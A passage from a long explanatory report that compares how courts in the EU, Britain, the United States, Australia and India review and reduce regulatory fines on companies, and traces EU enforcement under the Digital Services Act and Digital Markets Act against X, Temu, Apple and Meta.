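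This uncertainty could push the Commission towards lower or higher fines. Officials might set lower fines if they dislike having a court correct them, though a lower starting point would not have protected the Commission from a reduction, because the judges were choosing the amount they preferred and not looking for an error that a more cautious official could have avoided. If officials came to expect a cut whatever they did, they could start higher to leave room for it. The judgment contains no evidence that they reason in either way.

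The Commission also lost rather little from the reduction. The finding against Intel stood, and Intel still owed €237 million. The court ordered the Commission to pay its own legal costs and half of Intel's. The lost €139 million would not have gone to the Commission's departments, because fines enter the general EU budget and reduce what member states contribute the following year, as the European Commission explains on its page about fines.

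The 2022 annulment did the Commission far more harm, cancelling a €1.06 billion fine and overturning most of a case that had taken nine years to reach a decision. A regulator worried about losing in court therefore has more reason to improve its evidence than to lower the gravity percentage by a point.

Unpredictable fines also affect companies that are deciding whether to break the law. In a set of principles published by the French Autorité de la concurrence (2020), Europe's competition authorities state that companies are more likely to change their behaviour if they understand how fines are calculated, provided that the fines are high enough to deter. However, a company that can calculate its fine exactly can treat it as a business expense, so the authorities also recommend keeping some discretion and avoiding purely arithmetical methods. The argument for discretion is strongest when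 the fine could turn out higher than expected. If companies come to believe that judges will usually reduce their fines, uncertainty about the court's view makes breaking the law look cheaper.

### Reductions in other cases

Courts have made both smaller and much larger cuts in other cases than in Intel's. The table shows the amounts before and after each ruling, and includes Google Shopping as an example of a fine the courts upheld in full.

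| Fine | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping (final ruling 2024) | €2.42 billion | €2.42 billion | None |
| Google Android (2022) | €4.343 billion | €4.125 billion | 5% |
| Intel (2025) | €376 million | €237 million | 37% |
| Amazon France Logistique (2025) | €32 million | €15 million | 53% |
| Credit Suisse (2025) | €83.2 million | €29 million | 65% |
| 1und1 (2020) | €9.55 million | €0.9 million | 91% |

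Google received the Android fine for contracts that promoted its search engine on phones running its Android operating system. Some contracts required phone makers to install Google Search and the Chrome browser if they wanted Google's app store. Others forbade them to sell devices with unapproved versions of Android. In a third group, Google agreed to share advertising revenue with phone makers and network operators if they installed no competing search service on an agreed range of devices.

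In September 2022 the General Court annulled the finding that the revenue-sharing contracts were unlawful in themselves. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court largely confirms the Commission's decision* (2022), it did so because the Commission's economic analysis of the contracts contained several errors and because the Commission had refused Google a hearing on that analysis after substantially expanding it.

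As in Intel's case, the judges rejected part of the infringement finding. This time, however, they set the new fine themselves instead of annulling the whole fine and leaving the Commission to calculate a new one. According to PPC Land, they replaced the Commission's single multiplier with three phases: an "exploratory" period until August 2012, the most intense period until March 2014, and a later one in which competitors had more room to compete. The new fine was only 5% lower than the original.

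Google appealed, arguing among other things that the General Court should have consulted it about each choice in calculating the fine. The Court of Justice rejected the appeal in July 2026 and approved the General Court's use of its unlimited jurisdiction (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). Judges do not have to disclose their method in advance if the company has had a general opportunity to argue about its fine, so the company and the Commission might not learn the method until the court rules.

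Even before the reduction, the Android fine was less than half the legal maximum of 10% of revenue. The Commission told the General Court that the fine came to 4.5% of Google's 2017 revenue, Courthouse News reported from the hearing.

In Google Shopping, the Commission fined Google over €2 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in its search results. In 2021 the General Court rejected a secondary finding in the decision, about effects on the market for general search. The Commission had not counted any sales from that market when it calculated the fine, so the amount did not change. The Court of Justice upheld the judgment in September 2024. A regulator can thus limit the effect of losing a weak part of its case by leaving that part out of the calculation.

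National courts review fines under the GDPR, and some can also set a new amount. In November 2020, the Bonn Regional Court reduced a €9.55 million fine that Germany's federal data protection regulator had imposed on 1und1, a German telecoms company. The company's call centre had given out customer information to callers who could state a customer's name and date of birth, and one caller got a former partner's new phone number this way. The judges agreed that 1und1 had broken the law but found the fine far too high. They considered the company's fault slight and the breach minor, because the weakness could not have exposed data on a massive scale. They also criticised the regulator for relying so heavily on turnover, which led to a very high fine for a minor breach because the company was large.

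This is the clearest example here of a court reducing a fine because it was disproportionate. The judges found that the regulator had punished a minor breach as if it were a serious one. Unlike in the Android case, they did not remove any part of the infringement, nor were they choosing between several acceptable amounts, as in Intel's. The fine was the smallest in the table, so even a fine that is modest by the technology industry's standards can be disproportionate if the breach is minor enough.

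The French Council of State more than halved the fine that the French data protection regulator had imposed on Amazon France Logistique for how it monitored its warehouse workers. The General Court cut Credit Suisse's fine by almost two-thirds in a case about a foreign-exchange trading cartel. The amounts alone do not show whether the judges found an error, removed part of the infringement or simply preferred another figure, so neither case can be counted as evidence that courts reduce fines for being excessive.

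Courts cut the smallest fines in this table by the largest percentages. That may be a coincidence, since these are prominent cases and not a representative sample.

### How often appeals reduce fines

Paul, Weiss cites 2017 research which found that almost 25% of competition appeals before the General Court led to a lower fine, but the firm does not name the study or give its sample or period. The Commission's 2011 factsheet gives a more favourable figure, stating that over 90% of the value of its fines survived on appeal. It also omits the sample and period, and it predates the annulment of Intel's €1.06 billion fine by more than ten years.

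The two figures measure different things and can both be true. If a court hears 100 appeals against fines of €100 million each and reduces 25 of the fines by 30% on average, it removes €750 million of the €10 billion total, and 92.5% of the value remains. If all fines were the same size, a 25% success rate would be compatible with the Commission's figure as long as the average reduction was below 40%. Actual fines vary enormously in size, so a few very large cases dominate any calculation by value. The 5% cut in the Android case removed about €218 million, some 25 times as much as the 91% cut for 1und1.

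Companies choose which fines to take to court, so neither figure measures how many of the Commission's fines are too high. Suppose the Commission fines 100 companies, and judges would reduce 15 of the fines if every company appealed. If only 60 companies appeal, including all 15 with a good case, the success rate is 25% rather than 15%. Companies that settled a cartel case in return for a 10% discount, or that escaped most of their fine by reporting the cartel, have less reason to appeal, so their fines are probably underrepresented in court.

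Selection can also push the rate down. A company with a €400 million fine and only a 5% chance of a 37% reduction can expect to gain:

0.05 × 0.37 × €400 million = €7.4 million.

That could pay for a lot of legal work, so companies appeal very large fines even when their case is weak. A low success rate for these appeals would then partly reflect the low cost of appealing relative to the fine.

The success rate also combines reductions with different causes. A study that counts any lower amount as a success would treat Intel, Android and 1und1 alike, although only the Bonn court, in 1und1, found that the regulator had misjudged the seriousness of the breach. To test whether courts restrain the size of penalties, researchers would need to separate fines reduced because they were excessive from fines reduced because the court rejected one of the regulator's findings.

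Even then, a low rate of reductions for excess would be hard to interpret. It could mean that judges rarely interfere with the amount the Commission chooses, which gives it little reason to be cautious. It could also mean that the Commission sets fines it expects judges to accept, so few excessive ones reach a court.

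## Limits on penalties in the United States, Britain, Australia and India

Courts outside the EU also limit what regulators can make companies pay, but they apply different tests. American judges strike down a fine as excessive only if it is grossly out of proportion to the offence, which few large companies can show. The right to a jury trial constrains some American agencies more than this rule does. Britain has stayed close to the EU's approach. Australia's highest court has ruled that a civil penalty need not match the seriousness of the breach, and India's has limited competition fines by restricting which sales the regulator can count when setting them.

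### The American ban on excessive fines

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive fines". Judges had little guidance on what that meant until *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the first case in which the US Supreme Court applied the ban.

In June 1994 customs inspectors at Los Angeles airport found that Hosep Bajakajian and his family, who were waiting for a flight to Italy, were carrying $357,144 in cash. Travellers may take any amount of cash out of the United States, but they must report sums above $10,000, and Bajakajian had told an inspector that he and his wife had $15,000. The money was lawful and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt, but a federal statute required the courts to confiscate all of it. The trial judge thought this extraordinarily harsh. He confiscated $15,000 and imposed a fine of $5,000, the maximum under the federal sentencing guidelines.

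The government sought the rest but lost five to four in the Supreme Court. The majority held that a financial punishment is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional to the gravity of a defendant's offense". Bajakajian was free to take the cash abroad, and his offence was failing to report it. The offence was unrelated to any other crime, and if nobody had noticed it, the government would have lost only the information that the cash had left the country. Confiscating all the cash would have cost him more than 70 times the maximum fine under the guidelines.

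The majority required a *gross* disproportion because choosing punishments is mainly the legislature's job and because judges cannot measure the gravity of an offence precisely. The resulting test is a loose version of balance, the last of the three parts of EU proportionality. It has no equivalent of the necessity test, so an American court does not have to ask whether a penalty of $50 million would have deterred a company as well as one of $100 million.

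The Supreme Court took two more decades to rule, in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), that the ban on excessive fines also applied to the states. Tyson Timbs had pleaded guilty to a drug offence, and Indiana wanted to keep the Land Rover in which he had carried heroin. He had bought it for about $42,000 with insurance money he received after his father's death. The maximum fine for his offence was $10,000. A local judge refused to let the state keep the car, but Indiana's highest court reversed the decision, holding that the ban bound only the federal government. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the case returned to Indiana, where Timbs won in 2021.

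### Why the ban seldom helps a large company

Bajakajian and Timbs each stood to lose property worth several times the highest fine they faced. A company fined within a statutory maximum cannot argue that its penalty exceeds the highest fine allowed. The legislature has approved fines of that size, and many courts presume that any fine below the maximum is constitutional.

O'Hear (2025), in *Our Anemic Excessive Fines Clause*, surveys how courts have applied the ban on excessive fines and finds that federal appeals courts have nearly always chosen the reading that protects defendants least. *Timbs* might have encouraged state courts to be stricter about fines, but O'Hear found only 52 published appellate decisions on excessiveness in the six years after it, and judges mostly rejected the challenges.

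The ban may not protect companies. The Supreme Court left that question open in 1989, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out. Other courts can avoid ruling on it by assuming that the ban applies and then finding that the fine is not excessive.

Washington's highest court did this with Meta, the owner of Facebook, in June 2026. State law requires anyone who sells political advertising to let the public inspect details such as who paid, how much, and which audience the advertiser targeted. Three people made 12 requests to Meta, and the company admitted that its answers had fallen short. According to the Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the trial judge counted each advertisement in each request as a separate violation, which made 822. He imposed the maximum of $10,000 for each and tripled the total because Meta had broken the law intentionally:

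822 × $10,000 × 3 = $24.66 million.

Meta argued that the law allowed one penalty per request. On that reading, even with the tripling, the maximum would have been:

12 × $10,000 × 3 = $360,000.

The judges split three ways on the penalty. Three accepted the trial judge's method of counting and would have upheld the penalty. Three would have counted each advertisement once, however many people had asked about it. The other three agreed with the trial judge's reading of the statute but thought the penalty unconstitutional. There was no majority for changing the penalty, so it stood. On the constitutional question, Meta lost by six votes to three. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026) describes the penalty as probably the largest for a campaign finance violation in American history.

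Meta had little prospect of doing better elsewhere, because Washington's courts, according to O'Hear, take the ban on excessive fines more seriously than any other state's. In 2021 the same court found about $550 in towing charges excessive for a man who lived in his truck and could not afford them. Considering what a person can afford will sometimes lead a court to spare someone poor a small fine, but it gives the court no reason to spare one of the world's richest companies a large one.

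Meta's penalty also shows that the total can be high even when the maximum per violation is low. The rule for counting violations multiplied the maximum by almost 70, and the Constitution did not prevent this.

One large exception came in August 2025, when a New York appeals court threw out an award of $464.6 million against Donald Trump and others for inflating the value of their property to get better terms from banks and insurers. The five judges disagreed about the fraud but all agreed that the award was unconstitutional, as JURIST's *New York appeals court rejects $465M award in Trump civil fraud case* (2025) reports. Two of them accepted that the fraud had done harm, but not enough to justify paying the state nearly half a billion dollars. The trial judge had calculated the award from the defendants' gains, not from a scale of fines in a statute, so the appeals court had less reason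 than usual to defer to the legislature. Trump's appeal was before New York's highest court in November 2026 (Simpson, *17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit*, 2026).

### The right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most federal lawsuits over money, but for decades many federal agencies fined companies in their own proceedings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, imposed a $300,000 penalty this way on the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm for fraud.

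In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings, without a jury. Civil penalties are a form of punishment, which was historically imposed by courts that sat with juries. The SEC's accusation also closely resembled fraud, and those courts had long heard fraud suits. An exception for "public rights" covers matters such as immigration, taxes and patents, but the court refused to extend it to securities fraud. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that more than 200 statutes let agencies impose civil penalties and that the ruling might put them in doubt.

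One of those agencies was the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Mobile phone companies had sold their customers' location data through intermediaries to services such as roadside assistance. In 2018 journalists reported that a Missouri sheriff had used one such service to track people after uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant. The FCC decided that the companies had not taken reasonable steps to protect the data. In 2024 it ordered T-Mobile to pay about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million.

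A company that receives such an order can pay and ask an appeals court to review it. That court has no jury and largely defers to the FCC on the facts. If the company does nothing, the Justice Department may sue for the money within five years, and the trial starts from scratch, regardless of the FCC's findings.

All four companies paid and argued in the appeals courts that the FCC had violated their right to a jury. AT&T won and the others lost, so the Supreme Court took up the AT&T and Verizon cases. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), it ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one, reasoning that the companies had never been obliged to pay. The FCC cannot seize a company's assets or charge interest on an unpaid penalty. It also cannot use the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings, although it can raise the underlying facts again. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties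 by taking part of a person's wages or tax refund.

The FCC kept its procedure because its fines do not bind anyone until the government wins in court. Justice Thomas agreed with the majority about juries but dissented because he would have given the companies their money back. He thought they had paid because they honestly believed they had to.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, suggests that more companies may now refuse to pay a penalty and wait to be sued. The Justice Department could decide that a case is not worth its lawyers' time, even if the FCC thinks the breach is clear. The same could happen to other agencies, since at least eleven other federal statutes use a similar procedure. But companies may still choose to pay, because a trial is expensive and, as the phone companies told the court, no carrier wants to "thumb its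 nose at its principal regulator".

At the trial, a company can dispute the FCC's reading of the law as well as the facts. According to the law firm HWG LLP (2026), it should also be able to argue that the violation does not justify the size of the penalty. The jury does not have to set the amount, because the Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987) that a judge can set a civil penalty after a jury decides that the defendant broke the law.

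In the EU, a company has to sue to escape a fine and must cover it while the case continues, whereas under the FCC's procedure the government has to sue to collect. An agency that has to sue has a reason to ask for a sum the company would rather pay than contest, so the jury right could encourage small penalties in a way that the ban on excessive fines does not. The phone companies' penalties are poor evidence of whether it does, because the FCC set them before the court ruled that companies could safely ignore them.

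This constraint applies to federal agencies. The Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts, and the state attorneys general who enforce the new laws on frontier developers have to ask a court for a penalty anyway.

### Britain: the regulator's own cuts

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), must consider whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, as EU regulators must.

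A company can appeal to a specialist tribunal, which can look at the facts afresh. If the tribunal thinks the ICO should have used its discretion differently, it can substitute any fine the ICO could have imposed. The ICO's first GDPR fine was £275,000, for a London pharmacy that had left patients' documents in unlocked containers behind its premises. In August 2021 the tribunal reduced it to £92,000, largely because there were far fewer documents than the ICO had assumed.

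The tribunal's powers over fines differ from one law to another. Ofcom, the communications regulator, must also keep its fines under the Online Safety Act proportionate, but on appeal the tribunal can only cancel a fine and send the matter back to Ofcom.

The best-known reductions in British fines happened before any appeal. In July 2019 the ICO said it intended to fine British Airways £183.4 million and the hotel group Marriott £99.2 million for failing to protect customers' data from hackers. The attack on British Airways had exposed the details of more than 400,000 people, including many payment card numbers. Marriott had bought the Starwood hotel chain in 2016 without noticing that hackers were already inside its reservation system, which held an estimated 339 million guest records. In October 2020 the ICO fined British Airways £20 million and Marriott £18.4 million.

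Many people put the cuts down to the pandemic, which had grounded aircraft and emptied hotels. The ICO's penalty notices show that it played a small part:

| | British Airways | Marriott |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed fine, July 2019 | £183.4 million | £99.2 million |
| New starting point, October 2020 | £30 million | £28 million |
| After a 20% reduction for mitigating factors | £24 million | £22.4 million |
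| After a £4 million reduction for the pandemic | £20 million | £18.4 million |

The pandemic accounted for about 2% of the total cut in British Airways' penalty and 5% of the cut in Marriott's. The 20% reduction for steps such as informing customers, cooperating with the ICO and improving security accounted for 4% of the cut for British Airways and 7% for Marriott.

Nearly all the rest came from a change in the starting point. The ICO had based its proposals on an unpublished draft procedure that tied fines to turnover. After the companies objected, the ICO set the draft aside and started again from the seriousness of each breach, treating turnover as one consideration among several. The companies had also disputed many of the ICO's findings, and the ICO did not quantify the effect of each argument.

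This fits the idea that regulators lower fines because they expect judges to review them. An unpublished formula would have been hard to defend before a tribunal that could replace the amount, and both companies could afford to appeal. But the ICO might equally have changed its mind because the objections were good. A regulator that proposes a fine and invites replies is supposed to be open to persuasion, whether or not the fine can be appealed.

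The £20 million fine was 89% lower than the £183.4 million proposal, but no tribunal considered either amount, so the difference does not show that the British system cuts fines by that much.

### Australia: a penalty large enough to deter

Australian regulators usually have to ask a court to impose a large civil penalty, so a judge sets the amount from the start. The High Court, Australia's highest court, decided what the judge should aim to achieve in *Australian Building and Construction Commissioner v Pattinson* (2022).

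The case concerned a building workers' union. In September 2018 Kevin Pattinson, its representative at a construction site in Victoria, told two workers that they had to join the union to work there. This was untrue and illegal. Nobody threatened them, and the incident was fairly minor on its own. But the union had insisted for years on "no ticket, no start", meaning no work without a union card, and courts had penalised it many times for breaking workplace law.

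The trial judge imposed the maximum penalty of A$63,000 on the union and A$6,000 on Pattinson. An appeals court lowered the penalties to A$40,000 and A$4,500. It reasoned that judges should reserve the maximum for the most serious breaches and that a long record could not make a modest breach one of them.

The High Court restored the original penalties by six votes to one. The majority held that proportionality between punishment and offence belongs to criminal sentencing, where one aim is to give offenders what they deserve. Civil penalties instead aim to deter the wrongdoer and others from breaking the law. A judge should therefore set the amount reasonably necessary to deter them, and may impose the maximum even for a breach that is far from the worst of its kind. The union had treated earlier penalties as a cost of carrying on as before, which suggested that lower sums would not deter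 it.

The majority still held that a penalty must not be oppressive or exceed what deterrence reasonably requires. An honest company that has made a careless mistake, apologised and fixed the problem might need very little deterring.

Justice Edelman dissented. In his view, courts had long accepted that a civil penalty should be in some proportion to the seriousness of the wrong, and parliaments had set maximum penalties on the understanding that judges would keep them for the worst cases. Without these limits, a court could impose a severe penalty for a minor wrong if the wrongdoer was stubborn enough.

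The disagreement matters most for large companies. Suppose a small app developer and Plover, the imaginary video platform with €10 billion in yearly sales, each send customers the same misleading message. A penalty of €50,000 might deter the developer, but Plover takes in that much in about three minutes. Under the majority's reasoning, a judge can make Plover pay many times more for the same conduct because a smaller sum would not deter it. The German judges who cut 1und1's fine took nearly the opposite view of how much turnover should count.

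*Pattinson* is closer to the EU's necessity test than the American ban is, because the judge has to ask how large a penalty is needed. It gives much less weight to balance. It also lets a regulator cite a history of small penalties as evidence that anything milder would fail, much as a European regulator can cite ignored orders.

### India: which sales count

India's competition law let the Competition Commission of India fine a company up to 10% of its average turnover over the previous three years. The law did not make clear whether "turnover" meant all of the company's sales or only sales of the product concerned.

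In *Excel Crop Care v Competition Commission of India* (2017), the Supreme Court of India considered whether a fine should be based on a company's total turnover or only on its sales of the product involved. Three makers of aluminium phosphide tablets had offered the same price in a government tender, and the competition authority fined each of them 9% of its total turnover. For Excel Crop Care, which sold many other products, that came to about ₹639 million. A tribunal counted only sales of the tablets and reduced the fine by 95%, to about ₹29 million.

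The Supreme Court agreed with the tribunal. If the authority counted all sales, two companies that had played the same part in a cartel would pay very different fines because one of them also sold something else. The judges relied on proportionality and on the rule that courts should read an ambiguous penal law in favour of the person facing the penalty. They did not change the percentage, so the whole reduction came from counting fewer sales.

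Google benefited from this rule. In October 2022 the authority fined it ₹9.36 billion for abusing its dominant position, mainly by requiring app developers to use Google's own payment system in its Play app store. The authority based the fine on Google's revenue from all its business in India. In March 2025 the appeal tribunal upheld much of the case but counted only revenue from the Play store, and cut the fine by 77%, to ₹2.17 billion. Google and the competition authority both appealed, and the Supreme Court agreed in August 2025 to hear the appeals.

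By then Parliament had amended the law in 2023 to define turnover, for penalties, as worldwide turnover from all products and services. Guidelines issued in March 2024 combine this definition with the older rule. The authority starts with up to 30% of the average sales connected to the breach, and the final penalty must stay below 10% of worldwide turnover. This is much like the EU's method, except that the Indian authority may start from worldwide turnover if it cannot work out the relevant sales.

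Apple, which faces an Indian case over its app store, asked the Delhi High Court in November 2025 to strike down the new rule. It calculated that the rule exposed it to a penalty of up to $38 billion, about a tenth of its yearly worldwide sales, and called this disproportionate. It also objected that the authority could apply the rule to conduct from before the amendment. The argument for the change is that a fine based on Indian sales alone may be too small to deter a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. Apple's challenge was still pending at the end of 2025.

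Apple's figure is only a maximum, but under *Excel Crop Care* the maximum was tied to the product concerned. If the amendment survives, Indian and foreign companies will depend more on how the authority uses its discretion and whether the appeal tribunal is willing to replace the penalty with a different amount.

### The systems compared

| System | Test for the amount | Who sets it first | Can a court replace it? |
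|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | Proportionate to the breach; judges may also prefer another lawful amount | European Commission | Yes, up or down |
| United States, FCC penalties | Within the statute and not grossly disproportional to the offence | FCC, but its order does not bind the company | Yes, in a new trial; an appeals court can only uphold or cancel the order |
| Britain, data protection | Effective, proportionate and dissuasive | ICO | Yes |
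| Australia, civil penalties | Reasonably necessary to deter, and not oppressive | A court, at the regulator's request | Yes, on appeal if the first judge made an error |
| India, competition law | Proportionate; worldwide turnover now sets the cap, which Apple has challenged | Competition Commission of India | Yes |

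## Step-by-step enforcement against online platforms

Courts review decisions one at a time, but for a company, enforcement is a series of steps that can last for years. The law fixes some of these steps and lets the regulator choose the timing, the sums and sometimes the order. The European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), 785 days after its first request for information. X then had until January 2027 to correct two of its three breaches.

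### X: from a letter to a fine

The DSA began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. X failed to deliver a report on the risks of its service that day, and the Commission sent it questions about elections a week later. The table lists the steps that followed, with dates from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) and later announcements.

| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
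|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2023 | First request for information under the DSA | |
| 18 December 2023 | Commission opens proceedings | 67 |
| 12 July 2024 | Preliminary findings | 207 |
| 26 September 2024 | X replies | 76 |
| 5 December 2025 | €120 million fine and corrective orders | 435 |
| 16 February 2026 | X and its owners go to court | 73 |
| 15 July 2026 | Commission accepts X's action plan | 149 |
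| Mid-January 2027 | Deadline for carrying out the plan | About 184 |

The Commission sent X six simple requests for information, and X answered all of them. Officials also met X's representatives four times in early 2024, interviewed researchers and tested the site themselves.

X originally had until 9 August 2024 to answer the preliminary findings, and the Commission granted two extensions totalling 48 days. The longest wait was between X's answer and the Commission's decision, a stage for which the DSA sets no deadline. In February 2025 X asked for feedback on its arguments and a chance to discuss any remaining problems. The Commission replied two days later that it was still examining the arguments and was available for discussions. It took another nine months to decide.

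### How the Commission arrived at €120 million

The Commission imposed a separate fine for each breach:

| Breach | Fine | Nature of the breach, according to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Blue checkmarks that misled users about which accounts X had verified | €45 million | Particularly serious |
| An advertising archive that was slow, unreliable and hard to search | €35 million | At least serious |
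| Obstacles to researchers' access to public data | €40 million | At least serious |

The Commission first had to establish fault. X argued that the DSA was vague, that no court had interpreted it and that the Commission had given no useful guidance. The Commission answered that a company must study a new law before it takes effect, and that X could not have been unaware of its breaches. X also had almost two decades of experience giving researchers data.

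The checkmarks drew the largest fine because they deceived users directly and broke one of the DSA's few express prohibitions. The other two breaches harmed users indirectly, by making it harder for outsiders to spot scams or other dangers. Of these two, the Commission considered the obstacles to researchers more serious because they also made it harder to supervise X's compliance with its other duties.

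The Commission counted X's size against it, as X had between 94 million and 109 million monthly users in the EU, more than twice the number at which the strictest duties begin. It also considered the money X might have made from the breaches, such as from checkmark subscriptions, and the need to deter a group of companies as rich as Elon Musk's. The breaches had lasted at least 27 months, which the Commission called a medium duration.

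The European Commission counted in X's favour that the DSA was new and that this was the first decision of its kind. It found no aggravating circumstances. Recurrence was not a factor because X had no earlier DSA breach on record.

The decision lists these factors and then sets three round sums, without the kind of calculation the Commission uses for competition fines. Readers therefore cannot tell how much X saved because the law was new. The Commission relied on competition rulings under which, if it has no guidelines on fines, it need only set out clearly the factors it considered.

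It called the amounts proportionate because they were a small share of turnover, but the public version of the decision blacks out the percentages. X had supplied the turnover of its holding company and withheld that of Musk's wider group, which the Commission treated as a single business. The decision does state that the three fines together came to less than 6% of the holding company's turnover, so that turnover must have been at least:

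€120 million ÷ 0.06 = €2 billion.

The cap also applies to each breach separately. Based on a turnover of €2 billion, the Commission could have fined X up to €360 million for the three breaches, and much more if it had counted the turnover of Musk's other companies.

### What X did next

The decision gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmarks and 90 to fix them. X also had 90 working days to submit an action plan for the archive and for researchers' access. If X missed a deadline, it would incur periodic penalty payments. The Commission did not set a daily sum and cited only the legal ceiling of 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, that would be about €274,000 a day.

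X submitted its proposals for the checkmarks on time, according to heise online's *X concedes on initial EU demands*. It also had three months to cover the fine. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reports that it did, though the article doesn't make entirely clear whether X paid the money or gave a financial guarantee.

By July 2026, within about seven months of the fine, X had changed the label on its checkmarks from "verified" to "premium", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The Commission had also listed other changes, including clearer information about the mark and an end to misleading promotion of the accounts that carry it. Before the fine, X had tried a milder remedy, displaying a banner about its verification policy from May to September 2025, but the Commission did not think this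 ended the breach.

The other two breaches took longer to address. X promised to make its archive faster and improve its search, give eligible researchers free data, and lift its contractual ban on their scraping public posts. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national authorities, thought the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted it a month later after clarifying several points for X, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

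X then had six months to make the changes. The auditors' report is due within a further six months, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The Commission may therefore not know whether the plan has worked until July 2027, more than three and a half years after it opened proceedings.

### X's challenge in court

On 16 February 2026, X's Irish company and X Holdings jointly asked the General Court to annul the decision, and the parent company X.AI Holdings and Musk each did so separately, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The Commission had made all four liable for the whole €120 million, so it can collect the full amount from any of them.

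EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the eight arguments in X.AI Holdings' case. Most, if accepted, would defeat the fine regardless of its size. In three, the company disputes its liability for X's conduct, and in three more it contests the Commission's reading of the duties.

Another issue is the right to reply. The Commission had addressed its preliminary findings to X's Irish company, X Holdings and Musk, but it also fined X.AI Holdings. If the judges decide that X.AI Holdings did not have a proper chance to answer, they could annul the decision for that company only, and the others would still owe the full amount.

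Only the last argument is about the fine itself. X.AI Holdings says that the Commission gave too few reasons, used the wrong parameters, ignored the novelty of the breach and fined the company for a period before it existed. The complaint about novelty looks weak as summarised, since the Commission expressly counted the newness of the law in X's favour. The complaint about reasons looks stronger because the Commission published no starting amount or discount.

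Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department had applied in September 2026 to support X. Brett Shumate, a senior department official, accused the Commission of reaching for American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", but X runs its European service through a company in Dublin. The case was still pending at the time, and the Commission said it had "a solid case".

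### What the DSA left to the Commission

The corrective orders, the action plan for the archive and the researchers' data, and the Board's opinion on that plan were all compulsory. According to the timetable that EU Reporter, a news site, published with the decision, the Board has one month to give its opinion and the Commission then has another month to decide.

The Commission chose to fine X and set the amount, along with the number of working days for each order. It was free to reject X's plan when the Board found it inadequate, and could then have imposed periodic penalties. It also chose to decide the three transparency breaches first. According to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026), the investigation into illegal content and manipulated information, which began on the same day in December 2023, was still open in January 2026. That month the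 Commission also began investigating X's chatbot Grok.

TikTok's case shows how much difference these choices can make. TikTok and X had both faced provisional findings under the same article of the DSA. On the day the Commission fined X, it accepted binding commitments from TikTok to repair its advertising archive and did not fine TikTok.

The Chinese shopping platform Temu was the second company the Commission fined under the DSA, and its first fine was larger than X's. Temu had failed to properly assess the risk that its sellers would offer illegal and dangerous products. The Commission opened proceedings on 31 October 2024 and adopted preliminary findings in July 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that the Commission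 imposed the €200 million fine on 28 May 2026. That was 574 days after proceedings opened, compared with 718 days for X. Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit an action plan.

### Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act

Unlike the DSA, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets the Commission a target of deciding within 12 months of opening proceedings. The Commission almost met it in its first two decisions, against Apple and Meta.

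Apple had stopped app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had given EU users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between paying a monthly fee and letting it combine their personal data for advertising. The Commission thought Meta should also offer them a free version that used less of their data.

| | Apple | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Proceedings opened | 25 March 2024 | 25 March 2024 |
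| Preliminary findings | 24 June 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Fine, 23 April 2025 | €500 million | €200 million |
| Time from opening to fine | 394 days | 394 days |
| Next announced change | New App Store terms, 26 June 2025 | New choice over advertising, 8 December 2025 |
| Time from fine to change | 64 days | 229 days |

The DMA obliged the Commission to order both companies to stop the breaches. The fines were optional, as under the DSA, and so was the threat of periodic penalties if the companies did not comply within 60 days.

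Apple changed its terms when the deadline ran out. It let developers promote outside offers more freely but introduced complicated new fees, and then challenged the decision in court. By the end of 2025 the Commission had neither approved the new terms nor imposed a periodic penalty on Apple. Apple's quick response suggests that the deadline mattered, but its changes may not have been sufficient.

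Meta had changed its offer in November 2024, five months before the fine, by adding a free version with less personalised advertising. The fine therefore covered only the period from March to November 2024. The Commission was not satisfied with the new version and kept pressing Meta, which also went to court. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer users a clearer choice from January 2026.

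Neither company's fine came close to the maximum. Apple's worldwide sales were about $391 billion in its 2024 financial year, so the 10% cap would have allowed a fine of about $39 billion. Its actual fine was roughly 0.15% of sales. Even so, this first fine under the DMA was more than four times the first under the DSA.

On the same day, the Commission closed another DMA case against Apple, about how iPhone users choose their web browser. Apple had changed its design during the investigation, and that case ended without a fine.

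### Microsoft and the daily penalty

The Commission has only threatened X, Apple and Meta with periodic penalties, but it collected them from Microsoft in a competition case that shows how the measure works.

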